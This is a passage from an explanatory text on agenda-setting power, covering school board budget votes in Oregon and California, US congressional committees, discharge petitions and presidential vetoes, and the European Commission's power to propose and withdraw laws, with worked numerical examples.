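| Under 3,000 | 362 | 64% | 21% | 51% |
| 3,000–6,000 | 111 | 55% | 31% | 51% |
| Over 6,000 | 71 | 50% | 46% | 48% |

Boards in large districts look more like budget maximisers, since they asked for about the largest budget that half the voters would accept. Small districts often passed budgets by wide margins, which suggests their boards proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. A district with 10,000 pupils also spent nearly 10% more per pupil than a comparable one with 1,000.

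However, voters in a large district probably differ more from each other, so even the median voter's preferred budget would get a smaller share of the vote there. Romer and colleagues concluded that these differences were the main reason district size affected the vote, although their statistical model fitted best when it also allowed size to affect spending.

The second votes are harder to explain unless boards were trying to maximise their budgets, because the proposals got about half the vote in districts of every size. A board that wanted to please the median voter, and had misjudged her the first time, should have come back with a popular budget. Romer and colleagues suggest that the boards that lost the first vote were mostly those that had chosen to play "hardball".

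### Changing the rules in Oregon

These results come from comparing different districts, and districts with low fall-backs may differ in other ways. For example, a place that was farmland in 1916 might have filled up with young families who wanted to spend more on schools. A change in the fall-back within the same districts is a better test.

In 1987, Oregon changed how much a school district could spend if voters rejected its budget. Until then, this fall-back amount had often been zero or very low. Under the new "safety net", the district could still spend at least as much as in the previous year, without adjustment for inflation.

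In the setter model, a median voter whose ideal budget is 50 will accept up to 100 if the fall-back is zero, but only up to 70 if a safety net guarantees last year's budget of 30. If last year's budget was 100, the board can keep it however she votes, though inflation will reduce its value. The model therefore predicts that a safety net will make large increases harder for boards to win, but not that spending will fall.

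*The twilight of the setter?* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) found that the safety net sharply limited boards' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with a low fall-back. Since the boards kept their monopoly on proposals throughout, this is the most direct field evidence that part of the setter's power comes from the fall-back. But the study is a comparison over time, so other changes in Oregon in the late 1980s could have contributed to the result.

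The experiment ended in November 1990, when Oregon voters approved Measure 5, a limit on property taxes. According to Willamette Week's *Nov. 6, 1990* (2022), the measure effectively ended local control of school finance, and the state began to give districts roughly equal funding per pupil.

Oregon had earlier changed its rules on the number of proposals. In *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2015) used elections from 1980 to 1983 to test two predictions about boards that could put two budget proposals to voters at the same time. One prediction is that the second proposal should meet more opposition. For example, if it adds money to the first, everyone who wants the extra money also wants the first amount, but some voters want only the first amount.

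The second prediction is that a board that can choose how many proposals to make should make only one. With the same median voter and a fallback budget of zero, a single request for 100 would just pass. If the board splits the request into two parts of 50, she can approve the first and reject the second, which gives her the 50 she wants.

### California lowers the required majority

Most recent research concerns bonds, which districts sell to pay for buildings and repay from property taxes. If a bond fails, the schools stay open in their old buildings, so the board has a weaker threat than in Oregon. Ten states also require a supermajority to pass school bonds, according to Schoenholzer, Biasi and Lafortune's *Supermajority Requirements and Voter Preferences in U.S. School Capital Investments*.

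A supermajority requirement limits the setter because he has to satisfy someone who wants less than the median voter. Take the five voters from the earlier examples, with ideals of 20, 35, 50, 60 and 90, and suppose there is no bond if the measure fails. If the board needs two-thirds of the vote, it needs four of the five, including the voter at 35, who will accept no more than 70. If it needs 55%, three votes are enough, and it can ask for 100.

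In November 2000, California voters approved Proposition 39, which lowered the vote required to pass bonds from two-thirds to 55% for school and community college districts, but not for cities and counties. In *Relaxing Electoral Constraints in Local Education Funding*, Grosz and Milton (2022) used cities and counties as a comparison group in data from 1995 to 2016.

After the change, education districts were no more likely to propose a bond, but the amount they proposed rose by $48 per resident, or 59%. The bonds' share of the vote fell by 7 to 8 percentage points, less than the 11.7-point drop in the share required to pass. Boards thus asked for more money while also improving their chances of winning. The amount voters approved more than doubled, rising by $57 per resident.

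The larger proposals do not necessarily mean that boards wanted to spend more than voters did. They would mean that in Grosz and Milton's setter model, where every voter has the same ideal point and a board that agrees with its voters would propose the same amount whatever majority it needed. When voters differ, even a board that wants exactly what the median voter wants may propose more once the required majority falls. If the fall-back in the example above is 30 rather than zero, the voter at 35 will accept no more than 40. A board that wanted 50 would have to settle for 40 under the two-thirds rule, but could get 50 under the 55% rule.

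Milyo (2025), in comments on a later study of Proposition 39, notes that to use the lower requirement, districts also had to list their projects, accept annual audits, keep within a cap on the tax rate and hold the vote at a regular or statewide election. Districts could still choose another date, but then needed a two-thirds vote. Grosz and Milton found that bond votes moved heavily into even-numbered years, when most regular elections take place. Some of the change in results may therefore reflect who turned out, or voters' greater confidence that the money would be well spent.

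### Classrooms or athletic facilities

A board may agree with voters about how much to spend but not about what to buy. *How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending* (Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer, 2025), the later study on which Milyo commented, looks at both questions. It covers 7,511 school bond votes held in eight states between 1995 and 2017. About 73% of the bonds passed, with an average "yes" vote of 60%.

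The researchers used the ballot texts to sort spending into upgrades (such as athletic facilities, auditoriums and labs), basic infrastructure (such as roofs and heating) and expansion (such as new classrooms or land). In their model, a district decides whether to propose a bond, how large to make it and what to include. They infer voters' preferences from how the "yes" vote changes with a bond's size and contents. They then use those preferences and the district's choice of what to propose to infer the district's own preferences.

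They conclude that voters prefer more classroom space, while districts prefer upgrades. The evidence is strongest that voters dislike upgrades. Including upgrades in a proposal lowered the "yes" vote by about 2.6 percentage points, but including more classroom space had no statistically clear effect. On average, districts only slightly prefer basic infrastructure to upgrades, and upgrades to classroom space.

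Voters must accept or reject a measure as a whole. In June 2022, Fremont Union High School District in California asked for $275 million in a single measure that covered classrooms, science labs, arts facilities, ventilation and earthquake safety. Someone who wanted only safer buildings had to vote for the whole list to support them. The measure got 55.7% of the vote, just above the required 55%.

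Biasi and colleagues also estimate with their model that without Proposition 39, California's districts would have invested much less in school buildings, with only a slightly different mix of projects. Test scores would have grown 19% less, while house prices would have grown about as much as they did. A home buyer takes on the taxes that repay the bond, so prices in a district should fall if its bond pays for things that people value at less than their cost.

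Other studies also suggest that most of this money is well spent. In *What Works and for Whom?* (2025), Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer compare school districts in 29 states, setting those that narrowly passed bonds against those that narrowly rejected them, and find that extra spending on school buildings raises test scores and is efficient on average. Boyson and Liu (2024) made a similar comparison in California and found that test scores and house prices rose for up to four years after a bond passed.

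These results are evidence against the idea that boards routinely push through wasteful projects. But the boards may still have agenda power. When a bond needs 55% or two-thirds of the vote to pass, it can end up smaller than the median voter wants even if the board asks for as much as it can get. Oregon's boards needed only a simple majority, and some could threaten to close the schools.

What counts as the voters' interests is also unclear. In a working paper that preceded the 29-state study, Biasi and colleagues (2024) found that spending on athletic facilities raised house prices but not test scores, while spending on basic infrastructure raised test scores but not house prices. A board that builds a stadium may therefore go against residents' votes and still raise the value of their homes.

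Milyo doubts that votes reveal much about preferences for particular projects. One vote almost never decides an election, so most people have little reason to study a bond measure and may just follow endorsements or their trust in local government. In 2024 surveys he cites, 37% of people in the poorest fifth of households said they could hardly ever trust their local government to do the right thing, compared with 16% of everyone else. A board may have to ask distrustful voters for less than they would accept from a board they trusted, even if it wants the same schools they do.

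## Committees, Congress and the president's veto

Oregon's school boards decided both whether a budget came to a vote and what was in it. Committees of the US Congress have less control over the agenda. A bill introduced in the House goes first to a committee, which can keep it there or send a version to the full chamber (the floor). In *Gatekeeping and Monopoly Power of Committees* (1983), Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay distinguished the power to hold a bill back from the power to propose one under a closed rule.

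### When a committee blocks a bill

Suppose the median member of the floor has an ideal point of 0.5 and the committee has an ideal point of 0.8. If the committee releases a bill under an open rule, members will amend it to 0.5. The committee therefore chooses between 0.5 and the fall-back. It releases a bill if the fall-back is below 0.5 or above 1.1, because 0.5 is then closer to its ideal point, and it blocks the bill if the fall-back is between those figures.

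The table compares this with two other arrangements. In one, the committee also has a closed rule. In the other, the committee has no gatekeeping power and the floor writes the bill, but the committee can veto the result.

| Fall-back | Gate, open rule | Gate, closed rule | Veto, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
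| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

With only the power to block bills, the committee can protect a fall-back it likes, such as 0.7, but it can't get an outcome closer to its ideal than both the fall-back and the floor's favourite. It needs the closed rule to reach 0.8.

When the fall-back is 1.0, both sides would rather have 0.8. The committee still blocks, because once a bill is on the floor it can't stop members from amending 0.8 to 0.5. With a veto in place of the gate, the floor would offer 0.6. That is as far from the committee's ideal as 1.0 is, so the committee loses nothing, and the floor gains 0.4. (If the floor offered 0.65, both would gain.)

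Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel show in *Gatekeeping* (2006) that this comparison holds generally in their framework, where giving a player an ordinary veto is better than giving the same player gatekeeping power. It is then unclear why any body that writes its own rules would create a gatekeeper. After surveying real institutions, they doubted that true gatekeepers, who can hold back a bill without anyone being able to overrule them, are at all common.

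### The last stage and the majority party

Committees seem powerful even though the floor can amend most bills and can take them away from a committee. In *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, Shepsle and Weingast (1987) argue that this power comes from the end of the legislative process. When the House and Senate pass different versions of a bill, they can send negotiators to a conference to write a single text. The House's negotiators have traditionally come mostly from the committee that handled the bill, and each chamber then votes on the conference text without amending it.

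Suppose the fall-back is 0.7 and the floor forces a bill out of committee and passes it at 0.5. The committee's members prefer 0.7 and can let the bill die in conference. Floor members who foresee this have little reason to force the bill out. Shepsle and Weingast thought this explained why the House so rarely used its procedures for bypassing a committee. It could also explain how a change in one committee's membership can change policy, even though a bill needs the consent of both chambers.

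A conference gives the committee's members more than a veto, because they also help write the final text. If the fall-back is 0.1, they wouldn't kill a bill at 0.5, but if the Senate's negotiators agreed, they could bring back one at 0.8, and the House would accept it.

Keith Krehbiel replied in the same year that the floor can get around this veto too. It can accept the Senate's version as it stands, exchange amendments with the Senate without holding a conference, or instruct its negotiators. On this view, a committee has its veto only as long as a majority of the floor tolerates it.

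When a committee nearly always gets its bills through, it is hard to tell from the results whether it has a veto that everyone respects or is just good at guessing what the floor wants.

In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Cox and McCubbins argue that the majority party, rather than individual committees, controls the House's agenda. They say it has done so since the House adopted Speaker Thomas Reed's rules in 1890, and that it uses this control at nearly every stage to keep bills it dislikes off the floor. The calculation in the first column of the table still applies, but 0.8 now stands for what the majority party wants. Bills that would split the party don't reach the floor, whichever committee handles them.

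The majority party's control depends on its own members' votes. If its leaders aren't sure they can pass a bill, minority members can offer their votes in exchange for something. Jenkins, Monroe and Provins (2023), in *The best system is to have one party govern*, looked for signs of such bargains in bills on which the majority's leaders had counted votes in advance, assuming that these were the bills where the majority might need help. On those bills, more amendments passed over the majority party's opposition, and the minority lost more votes on amendments it supported. Both results fit a bargain in which the minority gets votes on its amendments but no guarantee that they will pass. But leaders also count votes on the most contentious bills, which might attract more amendments anyway.

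### Forcing the gate

House members can remove a bill from a committee by signing a discharge petition. Henderson (2026) explains in *What Is a Discharge Petition and How Does It Work* that with 218 signatures, a majority of the House's 435 seats, they can force a vote even if both the committee and the speaker refuse to hold one. The power to block a bill is therefore limited, and how limited depends on how hard it is to collect the signatures.

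The burden falls mostly on members of the majority party, who have to defy their own leaders in public. Manríquez (2026), in *Scoop*, describes members walking to the front of the chamber and signing by hand in a book that anyone can read.

Suppose the party leaders' ideal policy is 0.8, the median member's is 0.5, and signing a petition would hurt her as much as moving policy 0.3 further from her ideal. If the fall-back is 0.7, a forced vote would move policy only 0.2 closer to her ideal, so she doesn't sign and the leaders can keep blocking a vote. If the fall-back is 1.0, a forced vote would move policy 0.5 closer, so she signs. The leaders can prevent this by releasing a bill at 0.8 under a closed rule. She accepts it, and a petition to move policy from 0.8 to 0.5 would then gain her 0.3, no more than signing would hurt her. So petitions may influence policy even when nobody completes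 one, much as the threat of a citizens' initiative can.

Several petitions did succeed in 2025 and 2026. In November 2025, one forced a vote on releasing the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Only four Republicans had signed it, but the bill then passed by 427 votes to 1. President Trump had dropped his opposition two days before the vote, so the petition alone doesn't explain the change. Even so, the leaders had held back a bill that almost nobody was willing to vote against in public.

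The next month, four Republicans supplied the last signatures for a petition on extending health insurance subsidies. When the vote came in January 2026, 17 Republicans supported the extension. In both cases, some members voted for a bill but wouldn't sign the petition to bring it up, as we would expect if signing has drawbacks of its own.

The pattern continued through 2026. In June, Democrats were set to force three floor votes in a single week (Green, 2026, *Democrats exercise a House floor power grab amid small margins*). A bill on disability pay for veterans reached 218 signatures in mid-September (Roll Call, 2026, *Veterans benefit bill gets 218 signatures on discharge petition*). A second Epstein bill reached 218 on 11 November, with signatures from every Democrat and four Republicans (Lozano, 2026, *Epstein Files Bill Gets 218 Signatures, Clearing Path to House Vote*).

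Forcing a bill out of committee still takes time. A completed discharge petition has to wait seven legislative days before a signer can call for a vote, and days when the House doesn't sit don't count. The petition for the veterans' bill got its last signature on 15 September, but Newsroom America listed the floor votes for 12 November, more than eight weeks later.

A bill with broad support does not always get through either. In early September, a petition for a bill to protect some undocumented immigrants from deportation was stuck at 217 signatures, one short. Every Democrat and three Republicans had signed, and Manríquez points out that the last signature had to come from another Republican.

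These petitions succeeded in a House where the Republicans had a very thin majority, so a handful of defectors was enough. If the majority party had 30 seats to spare, the same rule would require several times as many defectors. The recent run of successful petitions therefore reflects the size of the majority at least as much as the strength of control over which bills reach the floor. A forced vote in the House also does not bind the Senate or the president.

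### What a committee seat is worth

If committee members write the bills that divide federal money, the Baron–Ferejohn model implies that their districts should get more of it than others.

*Estimating the Value of Proposal Power* (Knight, 2005) tested the agenda-setter advantage using federal money for transport projects in 1991 and 1998. Members of the committee that wrote the transport legislation secured more project spending for their districts than other representatives did. The evidence was more mixed on whether this advantage was as large as the model predicts. This resembles the laboratory results, in which proposers gained less than predicted.

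Members don't join committees at random. A representative whose district badly needs roads has good reason to seek a seat on the transport committee, and might have won the money without it. Knight considered several rival explanations, including party and the committee's role as a source of information, but comparing members with non-members can't easily rule out that the two groups already differed.

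Berry and Fowler (2015), in *Cardinals or Clerics?*, dealt with this by following the same people over time. Suppose a senator brings home $50 million a year both before and after she joins a committee, while senators who never join average $20 million. Comparing members with non-members makes the seat look as if it is worth $30 million a year, although the senator's own record shows that she gained nothing by joining.

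Something like this happened with earmarks, the sums that members of Congress set aside for particular local projects. Senators on the Appropriations Committee, which writes the spending bills, got more than twice as much earmark money as other senators. But the senators who joined the committee between the 2007–08 and 2009–10 Congresses had been getting almost as much as its members before they joined.

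Berry and Fowler then applied the method to decades of data on federal spending, comparing each change in spending on a member's constituents with the change for colleagues whose committee positions stayed the same. A seat on Appropriations made no detectable difference in either chamber, and neither did a seat on a more specialised committee, even for spending in its own field. A representative who joined the agriculture committee, for example, didn't get more farm money for her constituents.

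Hammond and Rosenstiel (2020), in *Measuring the Influence of Political Actors on the Federal Budget*, think the problem lies in the data. Berry and Fowler measured the money that was eventually spent. Later decisions, including some by officials outside Congress, affect where that money goes, and the records contain errors, so a real effect is harder to find. Hammond and Rosenstiel built a new data set of what Congress itself appropriated for military construction and ran the same analysis on both kinds of data. The spending data again showed no effect, but the appropriations data gave strong evidence that members used their committee positions to steer money to their constituencies.

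Both cases used the same method, so selection alone can't explain the disagreement. It also matters whether researchers measure money where the committee decides or much later in the process. Knight's transport projects were closer to the committee's own decisions, which may partly explain why he found an effect.

But bad spending data can't be the whole story either. Earmarks are also decisions by Congress, and the senators who joined Appropriations showed little gain in those. That comparison covers only a few senators and two Congresses, though, and military construction may be unusual in how closely Congress chooses the projects. Rosenstiel has since studied federal grants and again found that committee members change policy to benefit their states, according to Niskanen Center's *Do Congressional Committees Still Make Policy?*

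Researchers disagree less about committee leaders. Berry and Fowler found that the chairs of the Appropriations subcommittees, known in Congress as "cardinals", got significantly more money for their constituents, though only from programmes under their own subcommittee. The Baron–Ferejohn model predicts roughly this if the chair is the real proposer and the other committee members are just voters whose support the chair needs. A chair hires and directs most of the staff, schedules or blocks hearings, and runs the meetings at which the committee settles a bill's text.

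The match isn't perfect, because the senior minority member of each subcommittee also got more money without controlling the agenda. Seniority or bargaining skill may account for part of what looks like proposal power, or chairs may share the drafting with these members to make a bill easier to pass.

In a second study, which they summarise in *The power of committee chairs*, Berry and Fowler looked for influence beyond spending. They measured how far members' bills got, how much members received in campaign contributions, and how much lobbyists who had once worked for them could earn. Ordinary committee seats had small effects on all three, but becoming a chair had much larger ones. A member's score for moving bills stayed fairly flat until she became chair, then rose sharply and remained high while she kept the job.

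That timing makes it hard to argue that chairs were simply better legislators all along. But part of the jump may reflect whose name goes on the bill, since a chair may sponsor legislation that her party would have passed anyway. The contributions are harder to explain this way, because donors have money at stake and often began giving more shortly before a member took the chair.

### A veto that can lower spending but not raise it

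The setter model predicts that the power to veto spending bills will help a president who wants to spend less than Congress does, but will be nearly useless to one who wants to spend more.

Suppose Congress wants to spend 100 on a programme. The table shows the outcome for three presidents, first if a veto would leave the programme with nothing, then if it would keep spending at last year's level of 60.

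| President's ideal | Fall-back of 0 | Fall-back of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 60 |
| 70 | 100 | 80 |
| 150 | 100 | 100 |

If Congress wants 100 and the fall-back is zero, a president who prefers 40 will accept anything up to 80, so Congress has to stop there. A president who prefers 70 would accept up to 140, so his veto can't hold Congress below 100. If the fall-back is 60 instead, he will accept no more than 80, so Congress can't get the 100 it wants.

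The president who wants 150 gets 100 in both columns. He can threaten to veto 100 as too little, but Congress can ignore the threat because a veto would leave him with 60 or nothing, which he likes even less.

Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins found in *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions* (1988) that presidents who wanted to spend less than Congress held spending down, while those who wanted to spend more did not push it up. This is good evidence for the setter model in particular, because presidents who got their way through popularity or party loyalty should be able to move spending in both directions.

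One weakness of this kind of test is that researchers usually have to infer what a president wants from the budget he requests. A president who expects to bargain may request more or less than he wants. That could make the size of the effect harder to measure, but it is not obvious why it would produce an effect in only one direction.

The asymmetry comes from the fall-back, not from any general bias of vetoes towards small government. Suppose Congress wants to cut a programme to 100, the president wants 150, and the fall-back is 120, meaning that spending continues at that level if no new bill passes. The president vetoes anything below 120, so spending stays there. Social Security works like this, because benefits continue under existing law until Congress changes it. For programmes that need new money every year, the fall-back is usually low, so the veto helps a president who wants to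 spend less.

Because Congress can override a veto, it needs to satisfy only the president or the member whose vote would complete a two-thirds majority, whichever is easier. Suppose the president's ideal spending level is 40 and spending falls back to zero if no bill passes. If the deciding member's ideal is 45, she will support spending of up to 90, so Congress can override a veto and pass 90 rather than the 80 the president would accept. If her ideal is 30, she will support no more than 60, so Congress can get more by satisfying the president. The veto therefore helps a president most when more than a third of either chamber firmly supports him.

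### Passing the bill again

Charles Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000) examines vetoes under presidents from Harry Truman to George H. W. Bush. Vetoes were rare among bills as a whole but much more common among important ones, especially when the other party controlled Congress. After a veto, Congress often produced a new version of the bill that made concessions to the president. This fits the models in which the proposer learns from a refusal that the veto holder is harder to please than expected.

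In a well-known later case, President Clinton vetoed a Republican overhaul of welfare twice, first in December 1995 as part of a larger budget bill and again in January 1996. He signed a third version that August, after Congress had removed its planned changes to Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, and added money for child care.

Congress may send the president a popular bill that it knows he will veto, so that voters will blame him. In that case it has no reason to negotiate by offering concessions after the veto, and may be happy to let the bill die.

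Concessions are also an uncertain measure of what the president gained. Suppose his ideal point is 0.4 and the fall-back is 0. He vetoes a bill at 1, and Congress then passes one at 0.8, which he signs. A researcher who compared the two texts would record a concession of 0.2. Yet 0.8 is as far from his ideal as the fall-back is, so he is no better off than if he had vetoed the second bill too. The researcher can't tell whether the president gained anything without knowing his ideal point, which is usually what Congress was trying to find out.

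## The European Commission's sole right to propose laws

The US president can veto bills but can't introduce them, whereas the executive of the European Union (EU), the European Commission, proposes nearly all EU laws. The Commission has one member from each EU country. The Council, which consists of ministers from the national governments, and the directly elected European Parliament decide whether to pass the Commission's proposals.

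Article 17(2) of the Treaty on European Union gives the Commission the sole right to propose EU laws, with a few exceptions. For example, a quarter of the governments can propose a law on police cooperation. This right would give the Commission little advantage if the Council could rewrite proposals freely, but under Article 293 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council can generally amend a Commission proposal only by unanimous vote. To pass a proposal, the Council usually needs only a qualified majority, which means at least 55% of the governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Commission can also change its own proposal until the Council has acted, so an amendment it accepts needs only a qualified majority too.

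### Easier to accept than to change

*An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism* (Garrett and Tsebelis, 1996) illustrates the effect with a Council of seven governments, where five votes make a qualified majority. On a scale from less to more European integration, we can put the governments' ideal points at 1 through 7 and the Commission's at 8. Existing policy is at 1, because from about 1966 to 1986 every government in effect had a veto, so the least enthusiastic one could block any change.

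The Commission needs the votes of governments 3 to 7. Government 3 is the hardest of these to satisfy. It will accept anything up to 5, because existing policy is 2 away from its ideal, so the Commission proposes 5.

Governments 1 to 4 want a lower figure in that text, while 6 and 7 want a higher one, so no amendment can win all seven votes. Government 3 is in the position of the veto holder in the Romer–Rosenthal model. It has to choose between figures of 5 and 1, and it votes for 5.

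The Commission loses this advantage if the Council must be unanimous both to amend a law and to pass it, as is the case for most tax laws. Government 1 then blocks every increase. Even if all seven governments wanted some change, amending the Commission's text would be no harder than passing it.

### Parliament's amendments before 1993

Until 1987, Parliament mostly gave opinions on proposals. A new "cooperation" procedure then let it amend many of them at a second reading, after the Council had taken a position. George Tsebelis argued in 1994 that this made Parliament a "conditional agenda setter". König and Poeter (2001) quote his reasoning that if the Commission accepted an amendment, the Council could approve it by qualified majority but could change it only by unanimous vote.

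Suppose the Council has settled on 4. Parliament, whose ideal is also 8, changes the text to 5, and the Commission agrees. The governments can't unite behind any other figure, so government 3 again has to choose between 5 and existing policy. Without the Commission's support, Parliament's amendment would need all seven votes.

The best-known case is a 1989 law on exhaust emissions from small cars. The Council had agreed on weaker standards than Parliament wanted. Parliament's environment committee drafted amendments to restore the stricter standards, and members warned the Commission that they would reject the whole law if it didn't accept them. The Council could override a rejection only by a unanimous vote, and some governments sided with Parliament, so the Commission accepted the amendments.

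The Council then had three months to pass the stricter text by qualified majority, amend it unanimously or let the law fail. At least three governments agreed with Parliament, which ruled out an amendment. Failure would have left carmakers with a divided market and no idea which standards to prepare for, and that prospect helped Parliament as much as the voting rules did. A reluctant majority passed the stricter text, which may have added about £300 to the price of a small car.

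Garrett and Tsebelis also discuss workplace safety laws that seem to have been stricter overall than those of any of the 12 member states. Suppose that governments 4 to 7 all want 4, and that the Commission and Parliament offer 5. All seven governments would rather have 4, so they could unanimously amend the text to 4. But governments 1 and 2 may not want voters at home to see them supporting any increase. If those two refuse to vote for 4, the other five have to accept 5.

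Other researchers doubted that Parliament had this much power. Peter Moser objected that an amendment needs the Commission's support, and the Commission could have put the same text in its original proposal. If everyone's preferences are known and stay the same, Parliament's right to amend adds little. The right matters more if something changes between the two readings, or if Parliament can credibly threaten to reject the law. The car case involved such a threat, so it doesn't show how much power the right to amend gives Parliament without one.

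### A veto in place of the power to propose

In 1993, the Maastricht Treaty replaced cooperation with "codecision" in many areas, including the single market. Parliament could now reject a law, and the Council couldn't overrule it. Garrett and Tsebelis argued that Parliament had nevertheless lost some power, though most observers thought it had gained power.

Under codecision, a conciliation committee of Council and Parliament representatives tried to settle any disagreement over a law. If it failed, the Council could send Parliament a final text to accept or reject. Garrett and Tsebelis reason that government 3, whose vote is essential, would insist on its ideal policy, at 3. Parliament prefers 3 to the existing policy at 1, so it would never veto that text. Under the cooperation procedure, Parliament would have got a policy at 5.

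Parliament's veto protects laws it already likes. If policy is at 8 and the governments want to reduce it, Parliament can refuse. But a veto doesn't help a player who wants a larger change than the one proposed, such as a president who wants more spending than Congress.

Crombez (1999), in *Institutional Reform and Codecision in the European Union*, disagrees about what happened when conciliation failed. In his model, the governments and Parliament then vote on the Commission's original proposal, not on a text chosen by the Council. Suppose that proposal is 5. The committee can replace it only with a text that Parliament and five governments prefer. Parliament wants nothing lower than 5, and only two governments want anything higher, so 5 stands.

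| Procedure | Who shapes the final offer | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous Council | Any government can block | 1 |
| Cooperation | Commission and Parliament | 5 |
| Codecision, according to Garrett and Tsebelis | Council | 3 |
| Codecision, according to Crombez | Commission | 5 |

In Crombez's model, a Parliament whose ideal is 8 loses nothing from the 1993 change, and one that wants less integration gains. A Parliament whose ideal is 2 would accept nothing above 3, so the Commission could propose no more than that. When Parliament could only give an opinion, the Commission could have ignored it and proposed 5.

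Garrett and Tsebelis's result also depends on how the governments bargain among themselves. Governments 3 to 7 prefer anything between 3 and 5 to existing policy. Garrett and Tsebelis think it most reasonable that government 3 gets its way, but allow that government 4 might hold out for 4. If government 5 got its way, Parliament would be no worse off than under cooperation.

The Amsterdam Treaty changed the rules again in 1999. If conciliation fails, the proposed law now fails, so neither the Council nor the Commission has a text to fall back on. Tsebelis and Garrett (2000), in *Legislative Politics in the European Union*, accept that this made Parliament the Council's equal. But Crombez finds that the change made the Commission irrelevant under codecision and may even have weakened Parliament.

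With the seven governments, for example, the committee's text now competes only with existing policy at 1. Parliament can still get 5 if it has the upper hand in the committee, but the result is 3 if government 3 does. Another researcher, Bernard Steunenberg, had predicted that the reform would move policy towards Parliament's ideal, but Crombez points out that in Steunenberg's model only Parliament can make proposals in the committee.

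### Counting amendments

Under cooperation, the Council accepted 21% to 26% of Parliament's second-reading amendments, depending on the period. Under codecision, up to July 1997, it accepted 47% and settled another 12.5% by compromise. Acceptance rates for first-reading amendments hardly differed between the two procedures, at 41% to 46% under cooperation and about 43% under codecision.

These figures suggest that the veto helped Parliament, but that Parliament's power under the cooperation procedure was weaker than the simple model implies. From 1987 to 1993, the Commission accepted 475 of Parliament's 1,074 second-reading amendments, and the Council adopted 253. The Council therefore adopted at most 53% of the amendments the Commission had accepted. In the model, the Commission and Parliament know what will pass, so the Council should have adopted nearly all of them.

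But an acceptance rate doesn't measure influence directly. If Parliament asks for 3 and gets it, its acceptance rate is 100%, yet it would have more influence if it asked for 5 on one occasion and 6 on another and got only the 5. The counts also treat changes to wording and changes to emission limits alike, and the two procedures covered different sets of laws.

In *Legislative Procedures in the European Union*, Tsebelis, Jensen and colleagues (2001) traced the history of some 5,000 amendments under the two procedures and found partial support for both sides. Kasack's (2004) results cast doubt on the common expectation that the 1999 reform would increase Parliament's power.

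By the end of June 1999, 169 codecision procedures had ended, and only three had failed. The Council's version became law unchanged in 71 cases and Parliament's in 30, while 65 ended in a joint text from the committee. Like the president's veto, Parliament's veto could matter even though it was rarely used.

### The Commission's remaining power over the text

Codecision, now called the "ordinary legislative procedure", is the usual way to make EU law. The Council still needs unanimity to pass an amendment the Commission opposes, but Article 293 lifts this requirement once a proposal reaches conciliation. König, Lindberg and colleagues (2007) note that the Council and Parliament then vote on the conciliation committee's text under a closed rule, which bars amendments, so the committee has the agenda-setting power.

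Suppose Parliament's ideal is 4 and the Commission has proposed 5. In the Council, only four governments prefer 4 to 5. But if the committee offers 4, the choice is between 4 and existing policy at 1, and governments 3 to 7 prefer 4, just enough to pass it. The Commission can't protect its proposal at this stage.

Few laws need to go to conciliation, because Parliament and the Council increasingly agree at first reading, as charts in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Legislative resolutions adopted in plenary since 2004* (2024) show. They usually do so after "trilogues", which are informal closed meetings between the Commission, the Council and Parliament. The Commission still has some leverage in these meetings, since its objection would force the Council to be unanimous. That leverage depends on how much Parliament and the Council want to avoid the delay of conciliation. Laloux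 reports that studies disagree about how far trilogues change the Commission's proposals.

The rules at second reading now favour the Council. Its version becomes law unless a majority of all members of Parliament votes to amend or reject it. Parliament has 720 members, so opponents of the Council's text need 361 votes however many attend, which is about 60% if 600 vote. The Council can now present Parliament with a text that is easier to accept than to change, as Parliament once could with the amendments it sent to the Council.

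### Withdrawing a proposal

The Commission can also withdraw a proposal to prevent others from rewriting it. Everyone accepted that it could withdraw proposals for administrative reasons, such as when a proposal was out of date, but its right to withdraw them for political reasons was unsettled until *Council v Commission* (case C-409/13). The abstract of *Upholding the ‘Community method’* (2015) describes the case as the first test of this question in court.

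The case concerned emergency loans and grants to countries outside the EU. Lawmakers had approved each one separately, and the Commission proposed a general law that would let it make these decisions itself. According to the European Law Blog's *Curtailing the Commission's right to withdraw* (2015), Parliament and the Council thought the proposal left too little democratic scrutiny. They informally agreed to keep the full legislative procedure for each decision. The Commission argued that this would defeat the aim of acting quickly and withdrew its proposal, and the Council sued.

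The Council argued that the Commission's role by this stage was to mediate, as Maastricht University's *Protecting the Community Method* explains. The Court of Justice upheld the withdrawal in April 2015. The Commission may withdraw a proposal if it believes that amendments would weaken or change the proposal's aims, but judges can review its reasons, according to Agence Europe's *Commission may withdraw legislative proposal during negotiations* (2015). The Commission can no longer withdraw a proposal once the Council has approved Parliament's first-reading position, because the law is then adopted. At later stages, the Council and Parliament work from their own positions rather than from the Commission's proposal, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) adds.

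The Court denied that the Commission's power to withdraw a proposal amounted to a veto. But Peers (2015) thought the Commission could very easily justify a withdrawal, since it need only warn the other institutions at a trilogue or in a Council working group. In 2016, the institutions added rules on withdrawals to their agreement on how to make laws.

In bargaining terms, early withdrawal is closer to a veto than to a US committee's gatekeeping, because the Commission can see how the others want to change its text before it decides. The threat to withdraw is credible only if the Commission prefers the fall-back to the amended law. If existing policy were 1, a Commission at 8 wouldn't withdraw a proposal of 5 because others had cut it to 4. If existing policy were 6, it would withdraw a proposal of 7 that they wanted to turn into a law at 4. The aid case was like the second example, because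 the amended law would have kept the procedure that the Commission wanted to escape.

The Commission has continued to use this power. In February 2025, it announced plans to withdraw 37 proposals, including one on liability for harm caused by AI. That June, it said it intended to withdraw a proposed law on companies' environmental claims, objecting to the extension of the rules to very small firms. The announcement came days before what might have been the last trilogue on the law. Italy dropped its support, and Poland, which was chairing the Council, called off the meeting.

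### Who decides what the Commission proposes

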